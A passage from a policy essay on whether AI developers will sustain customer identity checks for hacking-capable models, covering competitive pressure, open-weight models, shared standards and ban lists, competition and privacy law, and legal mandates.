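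Williams and colleagues describe two ways standards could weaken. One company with weak safeguards could trigger a quick race to the bottom, or many companies could each accept a small increase in risk until the total became large. They also warn about legal liability. A company that dropped an ID check after a rival did would struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen the misuse the check was introduced to prevent.

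Companies have already applied this reasoning to a much larger commitment. An executive explained Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause development by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges. Pausing a frontier model is a far greater burden than asking some customers for identification, so a company that won't pause alone might still verify customers when its competitors don't.

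### Models that anyone can download

People can also avoid a check by using an open-weight model, and its developer cannot add a check once they have downloaded it. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the best open-weight models 6–7 months behind closed models in hacking ability. The leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so if the gap holds, an open-weight model will match its hacking ability by about March or April 2027.

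Other measurements vary, but none suggests a gap of years. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, tested the earlier GLM-5.2 and found it 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months for previous open models. CAISI, a US government testing centre, judged the same model "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI measured an average gap in general ability of four months since January 2026.

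A customer check on a new hacking model therefore gives defenders a head start of some months. The check is much less useful once people can download an equally capable model, and a company could reasonably relax it then. But to use a large downloaded model, someone still needs powerful hardware and some skill, or a company that will run it for them.

Open models can also draw honest customers away. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that these models cost much less to run and that users can easily get around their safeguards. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A defender who finds vetting slow or intrusive may also turn to an open model.

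Open models make cooperation between closed developers less rewarding. Suppose they raise each company's loss when both verify from 1 to 4, and the other numbers stay the same. Each company then earns b − 6, and following a rival is worthwhile only if b is above 10. A company would go first anyway if b were above 10, so no company would verify just because its rival had. An agreement could still benefit both if b is between 6 and 10, but someone would have to enforce it.

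### A common standard

If each company would verify its customers as long as its rivals did, a shared standard might be enough. The companies would need to agree on what counts as verification and let an auditor confirm that they all do it. Each could then vet its customers, confident that its rivals were doing the same. Anthropic suggests that standards bodies and auditors could play a similar role for developers' safety arguments until governments take it on.

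A standard could also save customers some work. The penetration-testing firm in Lyon now has to prove its identity and purpose separately to OpenAI and Anthropic. If both accepted the same certificates and references, or an approval from one trusted reviewer, the firm could apply once. Each company would then lose fewer customers because of verification. But a fraudster who got past a shared reviewer would have access at every company that relied on it.

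A voluntary standard fails when each company gains by leaving it. It could also end up requiring only what the least willing company will accept, such as a payment card and a phone number. All the developers would then comply without learning much more about their customers.

### Shared lists of banned customers

When one company bans a dangerous customer, that person can try another the same day. A shared list of banned customers could prevent this. The industry already shares information through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed an agreement there to exchange information on threats and vulnerabilities, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). By April 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also using the forum to detect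 distillation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). They do not appear to have announced such a list.

Competition law is one reason for companies to be careful about coordinating bans. In the US, an agreement among competitors to refuse a particular customer can be an illegal group boycott, and EU law also restricts agreements between competitors. The risk is unusually obvious with distillation, because the customers the companies want to exclude are often rival AI developers. Sharing evidence and letting each company decide for itself would be safer than having every company automatically enforce the others' bans.

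Privacy law limits what companies could put on a shared list. European law gives people the right to see data about themselves and have errors corrected, and it requires a company to have a lawful basis for passing someone's details to a competitor. These protections matter because a shared list spreads one company's mistakes to the others. Suppose three companies each wrongly ban a different 1,000 people. If all three enforce the same list, each of those 3,000 people loses three services instead of one.

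A list of names would also miss many of the worst cases. The resellers that Anthropic described used false identities and stolen API keys, so the names on their accounts would mostly be invented or belong to victims of theft. Network addresses, payment patterns and the timing of requests would help more, and companies could often share them without a customer's name. Some of these details still count as personal data in Europe, but sharing them would reveal much less than sharing passport details.

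### Legal duties

A law can help where a voluntary agreement would collapse. With b at 5, a company earns 2 by verifying alongside its rival and 4 by dropping the check, so it will comply if the expected penalty is more than 2. If the regulator catches only one violation in four, the fine has to be more than 8. A regulator that catches few violations would need very large fines or regular inspections.

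OpenAI has asked governments for some help with this kind of problem. In its October 2026 blueprint, it called for "harmonized frameworks" on transparency and accountability, and for governments to "shift incentives" so that safety keeps pace with capabilities. In December it argued that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI was writing about how fast companies should build stronger models, but the argument applies to customer checks too. The company also said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models despite the competitive disadvantage, so it does sometimes act before a rule requires it.

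The case for a legal duty to identify customers is strongest for access to models that are very capable at hacking or biology and have weakened safeguards. A mistake there could harm many people who never agreed to the risk, and the duty would affect relatively few customers. Someone without an acceptable passport could still use the ordinary model. A duty to identify every chatbot user would exclude far more people for less benefit.

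Lawmakers would also have to decide how much detail to write into the law. Naming particular documents could lock in a method that becomes outdated, but if the law requires only "appropriate" checks, companies will interpret that differently and the competitive pressure will return. California faces similar decisions as it puts its frontier AI law into practice. In *Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues expect the state's choices to affect AI governance elsewhere in the US and around the world.

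No single country's law would cover every developer, and open-weight models are a particular gap. The White House's voluntary framework provides for reviewing certain closed models for hacking risk but, according to The Next Web, does not cover open ones. Lawmakers could still require checks by companies that run open models for paying customers, since many people don't own the hardware to run a large model themselves. OpenAI's blueprint would legally require these hosts to secure their systems, and lawmakers could also require them to vet customers who want help with hacking. Customers could avoid that check by choosing a host in another country or buying their own hardware.
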